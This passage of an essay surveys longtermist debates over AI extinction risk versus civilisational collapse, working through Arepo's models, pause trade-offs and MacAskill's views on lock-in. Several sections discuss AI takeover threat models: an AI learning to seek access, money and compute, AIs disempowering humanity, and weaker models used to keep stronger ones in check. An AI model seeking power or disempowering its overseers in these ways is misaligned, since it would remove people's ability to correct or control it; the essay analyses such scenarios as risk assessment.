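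Arepo answered that this is almost the old thesis. Escaping would help a model only if the reward in training captured the complexity of the real world, which no training environment can do. Arepo agreed that models trained mainly on rewards would look more consistently goal-directed than today's, but they might still learn a short-sighted habit, like always "going right", and have no plan for the world. Evolution also selects for results, yet it has produced many organisms that do not ruthlessly maximise anything. Arepo added that critics imagine a dangerous new kind of AI without the safeguards likely to accompany it. Powerful language models might help to control it, and early, weak versions might misbehave openly enough to warn people.

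The argument about complexity is weaker than it looks, because a model could learn from many different training tasks that access, money and computing power are useful, and apply this elsewhere, without a reward that represents the whole world. The example of evolution is also ambiguous, since humans are not ruthless maximisers but still took control of the planet from other species. Arepo makes a stronger point in saying that an unfamiliar technology calls for caution but does not justify near-certainty that it will kill everyone.

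Philosophers have also raised doubts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the thesis and finds partial support. Even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards keeping its desires as they are, but these biases fall far short of a plan to disempower humanity.

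If these doubts are right, AI is less dangerous overall, but collapse may account for a larger share of the remaining danger. Suppose the doubts lower the chance of AI-caused extinction in the table from 5% to 2% and leave the chance of collapse at 5%. At a friction of 4, the total expected loss falls from about 6.8 points to 3.8, while the share from collapse rises from 26% to 47%. That share would rise less if many AI-caused collapses also began with an AI seeking power, because those collapses would become less likely too.

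### AGI that goes well

The third condition is that a good AGI would solve all our other problems. Arepo considers an alternative in which life with benign AGI is less like a stable utopia and more like a faster version of business as usual, with many of the same risks. People would then still need to plan for those risks, even if AGI was close and a bad one would have killed everyone. This is the third outcome Arepo described in 2024, in which AGI becomes one more powerful tool.

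In Arepo's equation, faster progress improves our chance of getting through only if the annual risk grows by a smaller factor than the speed of progress. In the favourable case, with 40 years left at a 0.1% annual risk, the chance is 96%. If AGI makes progress ten times faster, only four years remain, and the chance rises to 99.6% if the annual risk stays the same. If the risk also becomes ten times higher, because people invent and deploy weapons ten times faster, the chance is 96% again. At twenty times the original risk, it falls to 92%. (These figures are not Arepo's.)

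For the same reason, early AGI does not mean the third condition is met. The timing table applies only if other dangers end when AGI arrives. If they continue and AGI arrives in three years, there would be three years of ordinary risk followed by an unknown period of accelerated risk, and the total risk could be larger than if AGI had come later.

Even an AGI that removed nuclear and biological dangers might leave the danger from AI itself. How much danger remains depends on whether AI safety is, in Arepo's phrase, a "one-and-done problem" or one that returns with each successor. The difference is large if the chance of success stays the same each time. With a 95% chance per generation, people who need to succeed once have a 95% chance, people who need to succeed ten times have 60%, and people who need to succeed twenty times have 36%. (This example and the next are not Arepo's.)

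However, safe systems could help people make later ones safe. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with every generation, the chance that every generation succeeds is about 90%, however many there are. A series of AI systems could therefore lead to existential security if the risk falls quickly enough. Arepo suggests that strong language models might keep a more dangerous kind of AI in check, and if that worked, it would be one way for this to happen.

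There may be little time between generations. Leibo and colleagues place human-level AGI on a continuum of machine intelligence that continues far beyond it, so the first AGI is unlikely to be the last system people have to make safe. Bensinger and colleagues expect human-level systems to lead quickly to much stronger ones, and cite Go as a precedent. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AGI follows a similar course, people could have only months to learn from a safe human-level system before they faced a much more capable one.

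## 2025 and 2026: what it would change in AI priorities

Arepo ended the October essay by urging longtermists to treat disasters short of extinction as almost as urgent as extinction itself. Michael Dickens replied that this depends on the numbers, which he suspected favour prioritising extinction risk. He still thought the topic worth exploring. He wrote that people who are 90% sure one cause beats another tend to spend so little on the second that extra money would do more good there.

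Arepo's rough estimate for Dickens, once corrected, puts the expected loss from such disasters over the next 10 to 20 years at 1 to 3 points, on a scale where certain extinction is 100. That assumes a 1% to 2% annual risk and a cut of a tenth in the chance of flourishing, but Arepo thinks the real cut is much larger. In the pessimistic run of the full calculator, a fall to a preindustrial state costs 0.44 units, and at that price the expected loss is 4 to 15 points. (The second range is not Arepo's, and it assumes that every catastrophe ends in a preindustrial state.)

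On the same scale, a 10% chance of extinction from AI is a loss of 10 points. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten over a century, though he meant existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's two figures are 10% and more than 50%. Other estimates are lower. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 1% by 2100 in a 2022 survey, and the Metaculus forecast was about 4% in 2025. Both of these cover extinction from every cause, so AI's part can only be smaller.

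*All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, a Forum page, includes a dispute over the low figures. Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, told Arepo that most people in that job have far less faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions. He added that people he knew at the UK's AI Security Institute put the chance of extinction well above 10%.

If a catastrophe causes a cut of a tenth, other catastrophes clearly outweigh extinction from AI only for someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure. If it causes a loss of 0.44 units, they can rival extinction from AI on Ord's estimate. Both results depend on the annual risk of 1% to 2%. Even with the 0.44-unit loss, the expected loss over 20 years is 2.6 points at an annual risk of 0.3% and 0.9 points at 0.1%.

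Where money should go also depends on how much of each danger a donor can remove and how long the benefit lasts. If AI accounts for 10 points and other catastrophes for 3, a donation to prevent other catastrophes has to remove more than three times as large a share of the danger to match a donation to AI safety. Arepo raised the second factor, duration, with Dickens. Halving a 1% annual risk for 20 years lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 9 percentage points, while halving it for a century lowers the chance by 24. Arepo's examples of lasting improvements were smaller nuclear arsenals and stable global governance.

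### Whether a 10% chance of transformative AI is enough

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (December 2025), Bouchard predicted a crash in AI investment and hoped it would make effective altruists reconsider their belief in imminent AGI. Bouchard's evidence included a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

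A commenter, Mjreard, replied that "unlikely" leaves room for a chance of 10% or more, and that this was more than enough to justify effective altruism's work on AI. The movement had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, and Mjreard thought it reasonable to stake them on such an important problem, which nobody else was handling well.

Arepo answered that this "could be dangerously wrong", because AI safety takes resources that might otherwise go to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. Mjreard thought an expected-value calculation already covered that tradeoff, since money spent on disarmament would be unavailable for AI safety in the 10% of cases where transformative AI was coming. Arepo agreed to compare expected values but said the 10% alone was not enough, because the answer also depends on when transformative AI might arrive if not this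 decade, on the annual risk of other catastrophes, and on their long-term harm. In Arepo's view, someone who expects a very long wait, or who accepts a 1% to 2% annual risk and long-term harm close to half that of extinction, should conclude that the movement is "relatively overspending" on AI.

Arepo's second set of assumptions gives an expected loss of 4.8 to 9.1 points over ten years. Mjreard's 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, so for AI to match that loss, the chance that its arrival leads to extinction would have to be between 48% and 91%. If the chance of arrival this decade is 50%, that threshold falls to between 10% and 18%. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.1%, the threshold is 5% even with Mjreard's 10% chance of arrival. None of these thresholds is Arepo's. The charge of overspending is therefore strongest for readers who think the risk of collapse is high and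 the chance of early transformative AI is low.

Mjreard also appealed to neglect, the idea that money goes furthest where few others are working. Arepo trusts this only as a rough first guide. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for instance, achieved a great deal in global health because others had already researched the field thoroughly.

### Arms races and China

Arepo also complained that some work done in the name of AI safety may raise the risk of war. Arepo cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's call to race China, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to sabotage rivals' AI projects that pass a certain threshold, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres that defy an international ban. Mjreard thought that Hendrycks and Yudkowsky were describing the standoff their strategies would lead to, and that very little of the movement's money reached any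 of these people. Arepo sharply rejected the first point. Yudkowsky had written of what we "need" to do, and the sabotage paper sets out measures to keep its standoff in place.

A policy of this kind can still be worthwhile in Arepo's model if it reduces the danger from AI enough. Suppose it doubles a 0.3% annual risk of collapse for ten years (the doubling is invented for illustration). That adds about 2.9 percentage points to the chance of a collapse, or 1.3 points of expected loss at 0.44 units per collapse. To be worthwhile, the policy would have to lower the chance of extinction from AI by more than 1.3 percentage points. Arepo would prefer research into forms of AI safety that do not worsen tensions with China, and ideally into ways to work with China on the main risks.

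David T, another commenter under Bouchard's post, extended the worry to peaceful measures. A pause won by well-argued lobbying could still do harm if the AI it stopped would have helped medical research and economic growth without ever becoming dangerous. He also pointed out that some AI safety strategies contradict each other. Some donors funded a charity that became a commercial AI developer, while others funded lobbyists trying to stop AI development, and it is hard to see how both could have been good causes. A large expected loss from AI is a reason to look for something useful to fund, but it doesn't show which of the opposing strategies is useful.

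### Measures that pay off after a collapse

Some precautions would help whether AI or something else caused the collapse. Reducing the number of warheads and planning how to feed survivors are the clearest cases. Arepo's example of an AI that shuts down communications would also be a reason for backup power and radio systems that work without the wider network, although Arepo does not list them.

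The essay's more unusual suggestions aim to reduce friction by leaving more for whoever rebuilds. One is to limit atmospheric carbon dioxide by methods that would survive a collapse, and another is to recover the nutrients in sewage instead of pumping them into the ocean. These projects would have much longtermist priority only under a theory about later civilisations, and they would not help if an AI killed everyone.

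Arepo also finds a longtermist case for global health. An early death wastes the resources that went into raising someone, which slows our progress through the time of perils. But people who survive go on consuming, so preventing early deaths could instead leave fewer resources, and Arepo gives no estimate of the effect. The ordinary reasons for preventing those deaths are much stronger than this longtermist one.

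### Faster technology and the price of a pause

In Arepo's model, faster technology is better, other things being equal, and possibly even if it adds some catastrophic risk. A faster civilisation spends fewer years in danger. It also uses up fewer resources before its fate is decided, which makes progress easier for any successors. Slowing AI therefore has a downside, and Arepo was already considering this trade-off in 2024. One of the worked examples in *two tools for rethinking existential risk* is a legal campaign to restrict computing power, which would lower the annual risk of extinction from AI but delay the settlement of other planets.

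If a ten-year pause adds ten years to the time of perils, then under the success equation it multiplies our chance of getting through by (1 − r)^10, however many years were left. The next table compares this reduction with a 10% chance that AGI drives humanity extinct on arrival, a calculation that is not Arepo's. The third column treats any collapse as complete failure, as the equation does, and the fourth counts it as a loss of 0.44 units.

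| Annual collapse risk | Cut in the chance of success | AI risk the pause must remove, if collapse is failure | AI risk the pause must remove, if collapse costs 0.44 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 1.6% | 15% | more than the whole 10 | 6.3 points |

At the two lower risks, a pause is worthwhile even if it makes AGI only moderately safer. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 7% would be enough in both rows. At 1.6% a year, the pause has to remove most of the danger from AI, or more than all of it. Readers who accept Arepo's highest risk estimate therefore have a serious reason to oppose a long pause, unless they think the risk of extinction from AGI is much higher than 10%.

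The table probably overstates the danger that a pause in AI would add. Other technology would continue to improve during the pause, so ten years without AGI might add fewer than ten years of danger. A pause could also keep new AI-designed weapons from becoming available. But it would use up another decade of resources, and enforcing it could cause conflict between states.

Arepo also doubts that forceful attempts to slow AI achieve much in practice, since people will have to face the risks of AGI anyway. If AGI would be just as dangerous ten years later, a pause doesn't reduce AI risk and has only downsides. Arepo weakly favours moderate regulation but worries that it could backfire, and is more sympathetic to a pause after mass unemployment or a major disaster.

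*Guys I might be an e/acc* (an e/acc, or effective accelerationist, wants faster technological progress) also weighs a ten-year pause, but by counting deaths among people alive now. It assumes that AI kills either everyone at once or nobody, and that AI makes no progress during the pause. Its author recognises that the answer may depend on how much a reader values humanity's long-term future. Arepo's objection to delay applies even to readers who care only about that future.

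### Longtermists' move away from extinction

By 2026 some longtermists had shifted their attention from extinction for reasons that had little to do with friction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed that people who once worked to prevent extinction were now often more concerned that a few people could use AI to seize extreme power. She thought some of this change was reasonable. AI systems had turned out to understand human wishes fairly well, which made a takeover by an AI with alien goals seem less likely. AI progress had also been too fast for governments to keep up with, but slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to control superintelligence, and she considered American governance worse than one might have expected.

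Hutchinson still had a strong reason to put extinction first. Most attempts to change the distant future lose their effect within years or centuries, but preventing extinction in the next decade continues to matter indefinitely. Extinction is therefore the clearest example of lock-in, an event that fixes some feature of the future for a very long time. She recognised that AGI could make other things permanent too. For example, dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but AI might make dictators immortal. She ended up unsure, but inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before.

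Ben Millwood questioned the special status of extinction. Saving humanity this decade has an enormous effect only if the risk of extinction later falls to almost nothing, since otherwise it only delays extinction. People who expect the risk to fall usually rely on space settlement, and he argued that settlement could preserve ideas and social structures just as it could preserve humanity. His point also applies to Arepo, whose confidence in the far future rests on independent settlements.

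Arepo commented on the thread on 19 May 2026, linking to the October essay and arguing that extinction is not the only event with predictable long-term effects, because the dispersal of resources has them too. Arepo said this makes it possible to estimate the harm from lesser catastrophes, and that imprecision is no reason to treat that harm as negligible. This is a fair answer to the worry that long-term effects wash out, because burned coal can't be recovered, whoever governs afterwards. Hutchinson replied only to Arepo's aside about rarely meeting people who still call themselves longtermists.

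The next day MacAskill gave a different reason for the shift. He argued that the human species survives in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI still spreads to the stars in essentially all such cases, so AI safety is about who guides the future. Even if a pandemic killed everyone, he expected another technological species to evolve, much as Vasco Grilo had argued in 2024. He therefore put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars below 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation above 50%, or somewhat lower if the effect also has to be predictable.

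Asked why an AI in power would spare anyone, MacAskill replied that keeping people alive would take very few resources, since today's whole civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's. He argued that killing everyone would take deliberate effort, and that only a small fraction of AI systems would need to care slightly about human survival, perhaps from nostalgia or to honour a promise. He put the chance that humans survive past 2100 after losing power at more than 50%, and maybe 80% or more. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, disagreed and saw compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. Linch, who mostly agreed with MacAskill, expected a takeover to kill either under 5% of people or over 95%.

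The first headline figure covers events that, on MacAskill's description, destroy everything of value, while the second covers any meaningful change, for better or worse. If those changes reduce the future's value by 2% on average, a 50% chance of one has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing everything. MacAskill's conclusion requires an average loss only slightly above 2%, which is why he thinks the comparison is so lopsided.

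MacAskill's 1% limit also conflicts with Arepo's results, even apart from AI. In the four calculator runs of 2024, a fall to a preindustrial state lowered the chance of becoming interstellar by 11 to 29 percentage points, so a one-in-ten chance of such a fall by 2100 would exceed that limit. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because MacAskill counts AI systems and future species whatever their values, while Arepo counts only life that the calculator's user thinks has value. The rest must be a disagreement about how likely a collapse is, or how hard it would be to try again.

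### Collapse and lock-in

Arepo and MacAskill both want longtermists to look beyond extinction, but they worry about different losses. Arepo worries about a future that people never reach. The model holds the quality of each life constant, so a galaxy under a tyrant is worth as much as a free one with the same population. *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), from Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill's series on better futures, starts from how well people or AI systems use the future. On this view, a stable global totalitarian regime can be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, and the coming century might permanently lock in values, institutions and shares of resources.

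Holding quality constant is easier to defend for a collapse than for a lock-in. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have suggested that values and democracy would probably be worse after a collapse, which would strengthen Arepo's case. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* finds their arguments too hasty. Its author thinks democracy would quite likely return, but is otherwise unsure whether a collapse would make things better or worse. The harm of a permanent dictatorship is entirely a fall in quality, so a model that leaves out quality counts no loss.

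The model only partly covers AI takeover. Users can enter a takeover as success or as extinction, but neither fits a future in which people survive comfortably under AI systems that put most of the galaxy to mediocre use. Arepo's unit of extinction could cover this case, but someone would still have to estimate how much value that future loses.

Arepo wrote in one comment that the calculator models MacAskill's concerns "pretty well" if "multiplanetary" is read as "post-AGI". Arepo was most likely responding to MacAskill's post on what he calls Sisyphus risk, the danger that a civilisation survives the arrival of AGI, collapses later and has to build AGI again. The relabelling works for that concern because the calculators already let a multiplanetary civilisation fall back and start over. But the inputs need some care, because Arepo expects danger to fall as settlements multiply, and a civilisation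 with AGI on a single planet has no such protection.

Users would also have to decide whether the second AGI is as dangerous as the first. Putz, commenting on the same post, thought people would see early on that the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI, and that this would change how they governed it and plausibly make the problem easier. Suppose the first AGI goes well with a probability of 0.8, and there is then a 10% chance of a collapse from which people recover. If the second AGI also has a 0.8 chance, the possibility of that collapse takes 1.6 percentage points off the chance of success (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2). If the forewarning halves the danger, it takes off 0.8. (These inputs are invented.)

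The relabelling does not address the concerns MacAskill raised under Hutchinson's post. If a dictator used AGI to take permanent control and then settled the galaxy, the calculators would count this as a move from the post-AGI state to the interstellar one, and therefore as a complete success.
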